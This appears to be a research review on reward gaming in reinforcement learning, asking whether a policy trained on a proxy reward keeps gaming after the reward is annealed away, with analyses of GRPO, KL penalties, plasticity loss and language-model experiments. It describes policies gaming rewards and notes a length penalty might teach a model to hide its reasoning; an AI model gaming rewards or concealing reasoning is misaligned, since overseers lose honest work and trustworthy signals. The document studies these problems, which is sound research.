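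2ε / (D_Z × e^(10B²T))

where D_Z is the largest difference between the rewards on Z and B is the greatest length of an output's feature vector, the list of numbers that represents the output. Distance here means the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any set of outputs.

Shang and colleagues consider bad outputs that are mistakenly rewarded, but their proof doesn't require the outputs in Z to be bad. We can take Z to be the honest attempts, and compare the correct terminal reward with a broken one that gives them zero reward. If honest attempts are rare enough, the two rewards train almost the same policy for a while, so the correct reward can start out with practically as weak a push against gaming as the broken one.

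The result also applies to honest attempts, but the period it guarantees is very short. With honesty at 0.1%, B and D_Z at 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the bound covers only about five updates. Under the two-action formula, the correct reward takes about 5,000 updates to raise honesty to 10%. The proposition is therefore compatible with a long lag and doesn't establish lock-in.

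The self-trapping described earlier can last arbitrarily long if the best output starts rare enough, and Shang and colleagues add that shared parameters can make it permanent. When the feature vectors of the best output and a mediocre one point in opposing directions, each update that favours the mediocre output also lowers the score of the best one, and the policy may never reach it. The earlier proof of eventual convergence doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a separate score for every action. Whether gaming and honesty oppose each other in this way in a real language model is an open question.

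### Habits that cost almost nothing

Even when a policy produces plenty of honest attempts, the terminal reward may be only slightly higher for them than for gaming. Suppose a gaming habit earned g = 1 from the proxy and lowers the terminal reward by d = 0.01. By the accumulated-gap rule, 1,000 steps of proxy training leave a deficit of 990, which takes 99,000 steps on the terminal reward alone to erase. In a run of ordinary length, this is indistinguishable from lock-in.

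GRPO's division by the spread doesn't make up for a small d when the same action succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. If honest attempts succeed 51% of the time and gamed ones 50%, the spread comes almost entirely from the luck of individual attempts and is about 0.5, so dividing by it turns a difference of 0.01 into only 0.02. The size of d cancelled out in the earlier calculation because each action had a fixed reward. The difference is also hard to detect in samples, since its standard error is still 0.7 percentage points with 10,000 attempts of each kind.

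### Credit for useless steps

A terminal reward scores the whole attempt, and GRPO gives every token in the attempt the same advantage. A useless step in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the task. Useless steps in failed attempts also get undeserved blame, so if a step is as common in failures as in successes, the credit and blame cancel on average. GRPO reinforces steps that correlate with success within the group, even if they didn't cause it.

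Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, so each success has an advantage of +0.94 and each failure −0.94. A redundant final check occurs in three of the successes but only one of the failures, because most failed attempts broke down before reaching it. The advantages of these four attempts add up to +1.87, so training makes the check more likely even though it contributed nothing.

Correct solutions can contain many commands that don't affect the final check, which leaves plenty of room for gaming that the terminal reward doesn't discourage. Li, Cai and colleagues traced which commands in 51 correct reference solutions to terminal tasks fed into the files and other resources that the final checker read. The median share was 57% across all the solutions and 18% across the 18 with at least five commands. The tracing can miss commands that only informed a decision, and these were reference solutions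 rather than attempts by a trained policy. The figures show that a score for the whole attempt can track the useful steps loosely, but they don't measure how much gaming that score preserves.

Li, Cai and colleagues use the traces to shift credit towards the connected commands. On one benchmark, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 25% of tasks, compared with 11% under ordinary GRPO. However, the weights they assign to steps are never negative. In a successful attempt, the least connected step gets a weight of zero, so training doesn't reinforce it but doesn't discourage it either. If a policy already had a useless habit, training would still not directly push it to drop the habit. Leftover tool calls in video editing, discussed in a later section, raise the same issue.

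### Is useless reasoning a residue of training?

The 2025 forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* applies this argument to chains of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. It argues that training reinforces reasoning that accompanied correct answers, whether or not the reasoning caused them. The model may later learn to answer without this reasoning, but an outcome reward gives it no incentive to stop writing it.

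Andy Arditi tested the idea on a model that approves or rejects loan applications. Training had rewarded it for following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadian applicants. When it reasoned as usual, the model followed the rule in 99.5% of cases. When Arditi forced it to answer immediately, it followed the rule in 73.6% of cases with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that did not ask for reasoning.

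The post concludes that the model mostly doesn't need its reasoning and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That reading is generous, because if guessing would match the rule half the time, the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Some of the reasoning text may therefore have contributed to its answers. The related loan experiments support the correlation argument more directly. In those experiments, training tended to make the model mention the relevant attribute more often where using it had initially correlated with correct answers, and less often where using it had correlated with wrong ones.

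In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only its final answers. They cut the model's reasoning off at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. The resulting score is near zero if the model would give the same answer without the reasoning. It ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks and fell during training on 19. On tasks where the reasoning had little effect on the answer, a model trained to answer without reasoning improved about as much.

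So outcome training can leave a lot of unneeded reasoning text in place. However, that text came from the instruction to reason rather than from a proxy reward, and Yu and colleagues did not change the reward midway. The closest equivalent in annealing would be a proxy that rewards visible reasoning steps and is then removed. By analogy, the model would probably keep writing those steps on tasks it can solve without them. In a related result, *Beyond Semantics* reports that GRPO training improved the accuracy of solutions but not the validity of the intermediate steps.

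However, text that looks useless isn't always a residue. According to *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), removing the illegible parts of a model's reasoning lowers its performance. To find out whether text is a residue, an experimenter has to delete it and check whether performance drops.

### What a length cost or a reference penalty changes

The simplest way to discourage a habit that doesn't lower the reward is to penalize length. If the penalty for the extra text is 0.04 per attempt, honesty's total advantage in the example with d = 0.01 rises to 0.05, and recovery takes 19,800 steps instead of 99,000. A commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* expected such a penalty to remove most of the useless reasoning. The post's author agreed that it would likely work but advised against it, because it might teach a model to hide its reasoning in fewer words.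 Neither had tested this.

A length penalty can also teach the policy to fail quickly when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose eight failed attempts differ only in length, with penalties from 0.01 to 0.08. Dividing by the small standard deviation gives the shortest failure an advantage of +1.43, more than a correct attempt gets when half its group succeeds. Something similar happened in Island Navigation, where each step loses 1 point. Most of the models that Çağatan and Zhao trained headed straight for the water, which ends the episode, because drowning early lost fewer points than wandering.

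Many training recipes also include a penalty for moving away from a reference model (a KL penalty). Its effect on gaming depends on which model serves as the reference. In the two-action case, with a penalty coefficient β, the best policy has

log-odds of honesty = log-odds in the reference model + d/β

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues cite 0.04 as a typical β. With d = 0.01, the second term is 0.25. If the reference is the original model and was honest half the time, the optimum is 56% honesty, and the penalty would restore 50% even if honesty had no advantage in terminal reward. If the designer resets the reference to the gamed policy at the end of the proxy phase, with 1% honesty, the optimum is only 1.3%. Gaming that would have faded very slowly without the penalty is then locked in. At d = 0.5, the terminal advantage is large enough that the optimum is almost completely honest with either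 reference.

The penalty can't supply a strategy that the reference model lacks. Çağatan and Zhao used a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, and their boats still went back and forth. In the puzzle world, where the starting model rarely switched tools, a very strong penalty with β = 1 raised the number of successful groups needed by about 50%.

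## Do neural networks become less able to change after early training?

The calculations so far assume that a network responds to an update the same way before and after the proxy phase. Experiments in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policy or its value estimates, show that this assumption can be false. Some agents stop improving after a bad start even though they have data that a new network could learn from. If a proxy phase had the same effect, annealing would remove the reward for gaming but leave a network that is poor at learning better behavior.

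### Training 100,000 times on 100 data points

Much of the evidence comes from agents with a *value network*, which estimates the return that will follow each action in each situation. The network usually learns by *bootstrapping*, meaning its target is the reward just received plus its own estimate for the next situation. Many of these agents also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that they repeatedly train on. They are *off-policy* learners, because older versions of the policy produced most of those steps. GRPO has no value network. In its basic form it is also *on-policy*, meaning it trains on attempts by the current policy and then discards them.

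A replay buffer gives early experience extra weight. Suppose an agent stores every step and draws one stored step at random after each new one. Over a million steps, it will draw step 1,000 about 6.9 times on average and step 500,000 about 0.7 times.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) named primacy bias in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and attributed it to overfitting on early data. They tested an extreme case, called heavy priming, by training agents to make a simulated four-legged robot run. The agents used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy method that trains both a policy and a value network. One agent trained normally, with one update per step. The other collected 100 data points and made 100,000 updates on them before starting normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

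To check whether the damaged agent had simply collected bad data, Nikishin and colleagues took a less extreme agent, which made nine updates per step and performed poorly on the same task. They gave its stored data to a new agent with the same settings and random initial weights, and the new agent's returns rose quickly towards the best achievable level. Both agents had started from random weights, but the new one began with a large buffer instead of an empty one, so the harm probably came from training heavily on little data. In a different task with rare rewards, an agent made no progress although about 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal.

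Unlike a GRPO policy that never samples an honest attempt, these agents had successes in their data and didn't learn from them.

### What periodic resets recovered

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset the last layers of the network to random weights and kept the replay buffer. They tested this on Atari 100k, which has 26 video games with limited play, and on the DeepMind Control Suite, which has simulated movement tasks. The scores are interquartile means, which leave out the top and bottom quarters of the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

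| Benchmark and agent | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k, SPR | last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |
| Control Suite, SAC | all | 200,000 | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
| Control Suite, DrQ | last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |

Performance fell after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps, because the new layers could learn from the data stored in the buffer. Periodically emptying the buffer was very harmful. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step, and at 32 updates they more than doubled SAC's performance. They brought no major benefit on a task where SAC already succeeded reliably.

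The gains show that something in the trained weights was limiting these agents, but not what it was, because a reset removes overfitted features, inactive units and overly large weights at once. A reset may also change which actions the agent explores.

### Dead units, growing weights and collapsing features

Later research studies the problem under the name plasticity loss. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, propose a definition that amounts to

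plasticity loss = error after training from the current weights − error after training from fresh weights

where both networks train on the same new task with the same budget. A positive value means that the earlier training made the network worse at learning the new task. The definition doesn't depend on what the network did before, or on whether it still does it.

One proposed mechanism is that individual units die. A common type of unit, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If training pushes the sum below zero for every input, the unit always outputs zero, no gradient passes through it, and its incoming weights stop changing. *Dormant* units are a looser category: units that are far less active on average than others in their layer. Klein and colleagues also describe evidence that unlearning can damage units. Just after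 a change of task, the gradients may shift a unit's weighted sum in the same direction for all examples, until the unit is always off or always on. An always-on ReLU is linear, so the network becomes less able to represent complicated functions. This matters for annealing, which also requires a network to unlearn something.

Weights also tend to grow during training. According to Klein and colleagues, large weights are associated with saturated units and a more sharply curved loss, where the gradient changes quickly as the weights move. Large weights can also slow learning directly when a normalization step follows a layer. Doubling all of that layer's weights leaves the normalized output unchanged but halves the gradient. Because the weights are also twice as large, the layer's function changes only a quarter as fast under plain gradient descent.

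The two-action model gives a rough idea of how this would affect a gaming habit. If the network responded only a quarter as strongly after the abrupt switch at step 1,000, the policy would return to even odds at step 5,000 instead of step 2,000. The lag would be four times as long, but the habit would still fade.

The remaining mechanism concerns *features*, the outputs of the last hidden layer, from which the final layer computes values or action scores. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, collect the features of n situations in a matrix Φ and define

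feature rank = number of singular values of Φ/√n above a threshold ε

A low rank means the features vary in only a few directions, which makes it harder for the final layer to distinguish situations. Lyle and colleagues measured the rank in agents that played Atari games. It declined consistently only in games with sparse rewards, and in some agents the features collapsed almost completely. One agent learned to play a sparse-reward version of Pong only after its features had recovered from such a collapse, so the damage isn't always permanent.

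They also tested directly how well networks fit new targets. They trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with target values from a randomly initialized network, and replaced the targets 30 times. Later targets became harder to fit with the same amount of training, especially for small networks. But networks with about a million parameters, far more than the task needed, fitted later targets better than earlier ones.

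### Does it happen without a replay buffer?

On-policy learners can lose plasticity too. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with PPO, an on-policy method. When they changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, the robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When they kept the friction constant, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode. By then, most of the network's units were dormant, its weights had grown and the rank of its features had fallen. Penalizing large weights reduced the damage, and performance kept improving when training also occasionally reinitialized a few little-used units.

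Juliani and Ash (2024) also used PPO in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent over ten rounds to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in small mazes. Between rounds, they shuffled the image's pixels, replaced the 100 mazes with new ones, or added new mazes to the old. Replacing the mazes harmed later learning even though the new ones came from the same distribution as the old.

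Resetting the final layer, which had worked for Nikishin and colleagues on Atari, failed in all three conditions. Methods that kept the weights small or close to their initial values worked better. In separate comparisons, agents with larger weights or more dead units had lost more performance. When Juliani and Ash analyzed five measures together, weight size still predicted training performance, but the number of dead units did not. Only the number of dead units predicted performance on test mazes. Juliani and Ash note that these correlations don't establish a cause.

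The cause is unsettled. Klein and colleagues argue that a sharply curved loss can't be the only cause, because resets outperformed an optimizer designed to reduce curvature even though resets left the curvature higher. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites papers with rival explanations in their titles, including spectral collapse, curvature, and noise combined with curvature. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study how the randomness of PPO's actions affects plasticity, and write that the causal mechanisms "have not been clearly identified".

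*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggested that primacy bias could be a case of plasticity loss. In their survey, Klein and colleagues report that researchers now explain the bias less by early overfitting and more by causes they can measure inside the network. They also report that heavily primed agents could match unprimed ones after Hussing and colleagues rescaled the value network's features to a fixed length.

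Bootstrapping may explain why this worked. The value network may overestimate the value of actions that rarely occur in its data, and its training target then includes that overestimate. The resulting errors produce large gradients, which make the weights grow and inflate the estimates further. Repeated training on a small, fixed set of data makes this worse. If this explanation is right, heavy priming ruins the agent's value estimates without necessarily giving it a lasting preference for what it experienced first.

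### When wrong labels become right

The closest parallel to annealing comes from image classification. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network for 2,500 passes through a set of labelled photographs. In one version, every label was wrong at the start, and they corrected a constant number after each pass until none were wrong after 1,000 passes. The share of wrong labels therefore fell linearly, much like the weight of a proxy reward under a linear schedule. The last 1,500 passes used only correct labels.

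| Condition during the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels throughout | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Few images, gradually increased to all | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The network unlearned the wrong labels almost perfectly on its training images, but it classified new images less well, and further training did not fix this. By analogy, an annealed policy might stop gaming on its training tasks and still do worse on unfamiliar ones. But the extra test errors are failures to generalize, not evidence of a return to the wrong labels, because the test images never had wrong labels in training. The network also received the right answer for every training image, while a policy under a terminal reward has to find the honest solution itself.

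Igl and colleagues attribute the result to *legacy features*, meaning that the network reuses features from early training if they are somewhat useful for the new task, instead of learning better ones. To test this, they trained networks first on data with a fixed share of errors and then on correct data. They measured how well the existing features could support the correct task after the first stage. Features that allowed only about 30% accuracy did little harm to final performance, but features that allowed about 60% reduced it markedly. If dead units were the main problem, the networks with nearly useless features should have suffered too.

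Designers choose a proxy reward because it is partly right, so this suggests that a good proxy may teach features that are useful enough to keep but not good enough to generalize. None of these experiments tested that with a reward.

To replace legacy features, Igl and colleagues periodically trained a fresh network to imitate the current one, then continued training with the fresh network. Combined with PPO, this improved performance in several games. The method is a weak cure for reward gaming, because a fresh network that imitates a gaming policy learns to game too, even though its features are new.

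### From these experiments to an annealed reward

None of these studies changed only the reward. In the closest reinforcement learning study, *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that value-based agents lost the ability to learn good policies as they cycled through a series of Atari games. Each new game changed the images and rules as well as the reward.

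| Experiment | Learner | What changed during training | Change in the reward or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikishin and colleagues, heavy priming | SAC, off-policy | number of updates per data point | none |
| Dohare and colleagues, walking robot | PPO, on-policy | floor friction, or nothing | none |
| Juliani and Ash | PPO, on-policy | pixel order or mazes | none |
| Abbas and colleagues | value-based | the whole game | new reward, with everything else |
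| Igl and colleagues, wrong labels | image classifier | labels | wrong labels became right |
| Lyle and colleagues, digit images | image network | target values | new arbitrary targets |

In the priming experiment, the rewards in the first 100 data points were correct, but the agent had too little data and trained on it too often. A proxy phase usually provides plenty of attempts but a partly wrong reward. Both problems can occur together if gaming confines the policy to a few situations, as it did with the cyclist who rode in circles. In the classification experiment, starting with few images did even more damage than starting with wrong labels.

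The replay buffer also makes a large difference. In an annealed off-policy run, the buffer would still hold gamed steps and the proxy rewards they earned. The agent would keep learning from them, even after a reset, unless the designer recalculated the stored rewards. Gaming could then persist because of old data rather than because the network had become hard to change. An on-policy learner discards its gamed attempts, so their influence survives mainly in the weights. GRPO also has no bootstrapped value network, so it lacks the feedback loop that may explain heavy priming.

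What does carry over to on-policy training is the decline that Dohare and colleagues and Juliani and Ash measured with PPO. But their networks went through millions of steps or repeated changes, while annealing changes the reward once. Dohare and colleagues write that plasticity loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. Against this, their robot collapsed on a task that never changed, so a long enough proxy phase could do damage before the decay even begins. The film-editing run with its 50 updates is a much shorter case, although steps in a simulator and updates of a language model are hard to compare. (The next section takes up the evidence from language models.)

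It's also unclear whether changing the target does much harm by itself, and Klein and colleagues report disagreement about this. One group found dormant units even when an agent learned from a fixed set of data, which suggests that changing targets are a cause. Another argues that a network can, in principle, adjust to new labels by changing only its output layer. If a policy's features already distinguish honest from gamed actions, changing that layer may be enough to stop the gaming.

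A dense proxy might even protect plasticity. Lyle and colleagues found higher feature ranks in games with denser rewards, and they conclude that large networks with rich learning signals resist capacity loss better than small networks with sparse ones. This suggests that a value network would be at greater risk in the last phase of annealing, when most rewards are zero. GRPO avoids this risk because its all-zero groups don't push the features towards a constant value.

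### Unable to learn, or attached to gaming?

A network with low plasticity should be slow to learn any new task, even one unrelated to gaming. But a policy that only has a habit of gaming should learn other tasks at normal speed and keep gaming only where that habit still dominates its choices.

Plasticity loss doesn't reliably preserve old behaviour, even behaviour that still earns reward. The robot that Dohare and colleagues trained on a constant floor learned to walk and then lost the ability, although walking was rewarded throughout. A network that could no longer change at all would keep every habit, including gaming, but the agents in these experiments kept changing. Plasticity loss could still prolong gaming indirectly. If the policy can't learn the honest solution, a gamed attempt that sometimes succeeds remains its best option, and the terminal reward will keep reinforcing it.

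Mei and Osband's digit experiment helps separate the two explanations, because longer training on the wrong target did no lasting harm under their modified gradient. If the networks had lost much of their ability to learn, reweighting the same kind of update should not have removed the delay so completely. Most of the delay probably came from the policy gradient's weak updates for rare actions. The networks were small and the task was easy, so this doesn't rule out plasticity loss in longer runs.

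An annealing experiment could test for lost plasticity directly by comparing a copy of the policy from the moment λ reaches zero with a copy from before the proxy phase. Each copy would be trained, in separate runs, on an unrelated task with frequent rewards and on written examples of honest solutions. If the later copy learns both more slowly, it has probably lost plasticity. If it learns both as fast as the earlier copy but keeps gaming under the terminal reward, the problem is the signal it gets from its own attempts. The unrelated task is needed as a control because honest solutions may start out less probable in the later copy, which alone could make them slower to learn.

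Klein and colleagues describe another diagnostic, called plasticity injection. It freezes the network's final part, h, and adds two identical, newly initialized copies of it with opposite signs:

output = h(frozen) + h(new, trainable) − h(new, frozen)

The new parts initially cancel each other out, so the injection doesn't immediately change behaviour, but it gives the network fresh weights to train. If learning then speeds up, plasticity loss was probably slowing it. A negative result would be less informative in an on-policy run, because Juliani and Ash found that injection did worse than no treatment in all three of their conditions, even though plasticity loss was clearly present.

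## Does early training have the same hold on language models?

For a language model, "early training" can mean pre-training on a huge amount of text, or the first few hundred updates of the reinforcement learning that follows, when a policy would learn to game a proxy. Most research on primacy bias in language models concerns pre-training, so it is only indirectly relevant to gaming.

### Models improve most on what they already know

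Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, define primacy bias as a model's tendency to over-rely on what it has already learned. Such a model improves most on problems it already handles well and makes little progress on harder ones. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. Their training runs differ in how evenly pre-training covered the material and in which problems reinforcement learning then uses, but the reward is always for correctness.

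They first pre-trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, with the i-th most common digit appearing in proportion to i^(−β). At β = 1.2, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained the networks with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for each correct label. The more uneven the pre-training data, the more updates a network needed to learn the rare digits. But the networks still reached perfect accuracy on those training examples, so the bias delayed learning but didn't prevent it.

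Nguyen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on competition mathematics. They sorted the problems by the model's accuracy in a preliminary run, dropped those it never solved, and trained separate copies on easy and hard problems. Accuracy rose on the easy problems and barely moved on the hard ones. The table gives Pass@128, the percentage of test problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. They trained the Qwen copies for 512 updates and used the same set-up for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

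| Model | Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen | all | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Qwen | easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Qwen | hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama | none | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
| Llama | all | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama | hard only | 57.8 | 51.6 | 89.1 |

Training on hard problems beat training on all problems in every column, but it is much less clear that it beat no training at all. The Qwen gains are about a point or less and come from a single run, and Llama ended below its starting score on two of the three benchmarks.

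When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only Qwen run to 2,048 updates, the model solved more and more problems that the original had failed to solve, but it also lost the ability to solve easier ones. They cite ProRL, a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence that long training helps most where the starting model does badly. So pre-training slows some kinds of learning but does not make them impossible.

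### Small changes to the weights

The mechanism they propose is *lazy training*. A lazy network stays so close to its starting weights θ₀ that a linear formula predicts its outputs:

output(θ) ≈ output(θ₀) + gradient at θ₀ × (θ − θ₀)

Such a network recombines the features it already has and forms few new ones. Nguyen and colleagues compared published models with their linear approximations, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained on written examples.

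A linear formula works for almost any network whose weights move little. The comparison therefore shows that reinforcement learning made small changes, but not that the models were incapable of larger ones. Nguyen and colleagues also found smaller gradients on hard problems, but even a perfectly flexible network would have smaller gradients there because few attempts succeed.

A proxy phase is itself reinforcement learning, so a policy may learn to game lazily, through a small shift in how it uses old features. If so, another small shift could undo the gaming, and the proxy phase would leave few legacy features of the kind that harmed the image classifiers trained on wrong labels. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence consistent with this from three 8-billion-parameter models. Every comparison of the models' internal representations before and after reinforcement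 learning scored above 0.998, on a scale where 1 means identical geometry.

They also tracked the weights of two of these models over about 960 updates. Most of the movement away from the starting weights came in the first 200 to 400 updates, after which the distance levelled off. The reward stayed the same throughout, so this levelling off does not show that behaviour learned in those early updates is then fixed. Once a policy gets most of the reward it can reach, its updates shrink or cancel out, but a new reward would push it in a new direction.

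Distance from the start also understates sideways movement. If the weights have moved one unit and then move another 0.3 at right angles, the distance grows by only 4%. In these runs, the share of weights that had changed by more than 1% kept growing, from about 1.5% at update 20 to 5–6% by update 960. Small changes can also have large effects. In the model Nemotron-H, reinforcement learning changed the weights by about 0.03% of their overall size, yet the pass rate on 200 held-out mathematics problems rose from 61.6% to 83.0%. Testing whether early behaviour becomes harder to change would require changing the reward at different points, say at updates 50 and 500, and comparing how quickly the policy adapts.

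### Two hundred passes over one batch

The nearest counterpart to the heavily primed robot is in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained 200 times on one small batch of mathematics data, then normally on the remaining data. Its mathematics performance had not recovered by the end. Liu and colleagues plot the damage but do not quantify it, and training stopped when the data ran out, so the model might have recovered in a longer run.

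They didn't try their remedy, Reset Replay, on the damaged model. They tested it in a milder setting, where a model trains on each batch of questions three times. Before each pass, the method moves some of the weights part of the way back to their initial values:

θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_initial

α is 0.5 by default, and the reset applies only to the layers that combine the outputs of the attention heads. The method also mixes in older data and trains directly on the preferred answers. On six mathematics benchmarks, the Llama model averaged 25.6 before training, 26.1 after ordinary DPO, 27.2 after three rounds of DPO without resets, and 28.4 with the full method.

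Varying α isolates the effect of the weight reset. With no reset (α = 1), the model scored 41.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 36.1% on the harder MATH. With a partial reset (α = 0.5), it scored 43.0% and 37.9%. A complete reset (α = 0) scored lower than no reset on both. Gains of this size are uncertain, because Liu and colleagues report averages of 38.0 in one table and 39.9 in another for what appears to be the same Qwen model and method.

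The Reset Replay paper attributes the gains to restored plasticity. In the Llama model, the share of dormant units rose from 7% to 59% during 200 updates of ordinary DPO, but reached only 17% with Reset Replay. However, the weights ended equally far from their starting point in both runs. In a Qwen model, dormancy under ordinary DPO peaked at 44% of the measured units and then fell to 26% without any reset. A stronger KL penalty also brought Qwen's average to 39.6, almost the same as the 39.9 with resets, so part of the benefit may come from keeping the model close to its starting point.

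Liu and colleagues distinguish DPO on stored answers from strictly on-policy methods such as PPO and RLVR, and say that using their resets with on-policy methods is underexplored. They add that if a method generates a batch of answers and then trains on it repeatedly, it is in effect learning offline. By that standard, the risk in an annealed run depends partly on how often it reuses each answer. A GRPO run that discards its answers after one update can't overfit a single batch in the same way. But a policy that games the proxy generates similar answers in every new batch, so a long proxy phase can still train the model on the same behaviour thousands of times.

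### Resetting the weights or the reference

A partial weight reset might reduce gaming even if it restores no plasticity. Suppose a policy was honest half the time before the proxy phase and 1.1% of the time after it. If the designer moves all the weights halfway back and the linear approximation holds, the log-odds of honesty also move halfway back, and honesty rises to about 9.5%. The chance that a group of eight attempts includes at least one honest attempt rises from 8.5% to 55%. The reset would also remove about half of any useful skill the proxy phase had taught. These figures are calculated rather than measured, since Liu and colleagues did not work with a gamed reward.

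Resetting the *reference policy* of the KL penalty, by contrast, leaves behaviour unchanged. It only replaces the reference with the current policy, so the penalty then measures divergence from that policy. Reset Replay does this after every pass, but Liu and colleagues don't measure its effect separately.

In the two-action case, the best policy's log-odds of honesty exceed the reference's by d/β, the terminal advantage divided by the penalty coefficient. If the designer resets the reference each time the policy reaches this optimum, the gains add up:

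log-odds after n cycles = initial log-odds + n × d/β

At d = 0.01 and β = 0.04, each cycle adds 0.25 to the log-odds of honesty, so a policy that starts at 1% honesty would need 19 cycles to pass 50%. Repeated resets under the terminal reward let even a small advantage accumulate, while each reset during the proxy phase lets the policy move further towards gaming.

### Does a larger model escape?

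Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured plasticity during very long pre-training. They trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the word embeddings, on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per turn. After each cycle they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its prediction error fell. At first, practice on other languages generally helped the larger models. Eventually every model became slower to learn Vietnamese, and the turning point came later in larger models:

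number of language turns before plasticity declines = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger lasts about 6.7 times as long. Extrapolated well beyond the tested sizes, the formula puts the turning point at 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for 7 billion. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of task are not necessary.

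Reinforcement learning involves far fewer tokens. If each of Nguyen and colleagues' 512 updates used 16 attempts at 256 problems, and every attempt reached the limit of 3,072 tokens, the total would be about 6.4 billion tokens. A proxy phase of that length seems unlikely to exhaust a model's plasticity by itself. Pre-training may already have reduced that plasticity, but then the model should be slower to learn gaming as well as to unlearn it. The comparison is rough because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, where each token may reduce plasticity more.

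Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, define primacy bias differently, as a lasting gap in performance on later data:

bias = loss when other data came first − loss when the target data came first

In the first experiments, image classifiers trained on random labels before learning the correct ones. Small networks ended with clearly lower accuracy than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels, even though they no longer reproduced most of the random labels. Wide networks showed almost no difference in accuracy. By analogy, gaming could disappear from a policy's behaviour and still impair what it learns next.

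Harwani and Zheng's language-model results are harder to interpret. Models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters spent the first half of training on English or on other data, such as code or German. In the second half, all of them trained on English for three updates out of four. At all three sizes, the models that started with other data ended with a higher English loss. But those models spent 37.5% of their updates on English, compared with 87.5% for the English-first models. Harwani and Zheng consider each phase largely long enough for convergence, although the billion-parameter model saw only 1.4 billion bytes of text in total. The gap may therefore be partly due to the smaller amount of English training rather than the order of training.

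Replacing 30% of the updates with English examples from the start reduced the gap. An annealed run is similar in that it also gives the terminal reward during the proxy phase. But this early exposure helps little if the policy produces hardly any correct answers at that stage.

Model size doesn't predict the benefit of Reset Replay either. Among five Qwen3 models, Reset Replay beat ordinary DPO by 7.6 points at 0.6 billion parameters and by more than 12 points at 14 billion, but did slightly worse than DPO at 1.7 billion and 8 billion.

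### An experiment that varied the reward

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, changed how rewards depended on a model's behaviour and then measured later learning. Two identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B played a game in which they pressed two buttons in a row, each either A or B. One copy usually earned a reward for pressing B and then A. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it pressed. After 64 updates, both copies learned a new game with different buttons and various target sequences.

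The copies that had controlled their rewards improved by 4.02 percentage points more in expected reward than their twins, which had not (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16), and were ahead in all eight pairs. Copies with no reward phase learned about as fast as the twins without control, so the difference came mostly from a benefit of control, not from damage to the twins. In a second experiment, both copies trained on identical, prewritten answers, and the copy whose rewards depended on those answers also learned faster afterwards.

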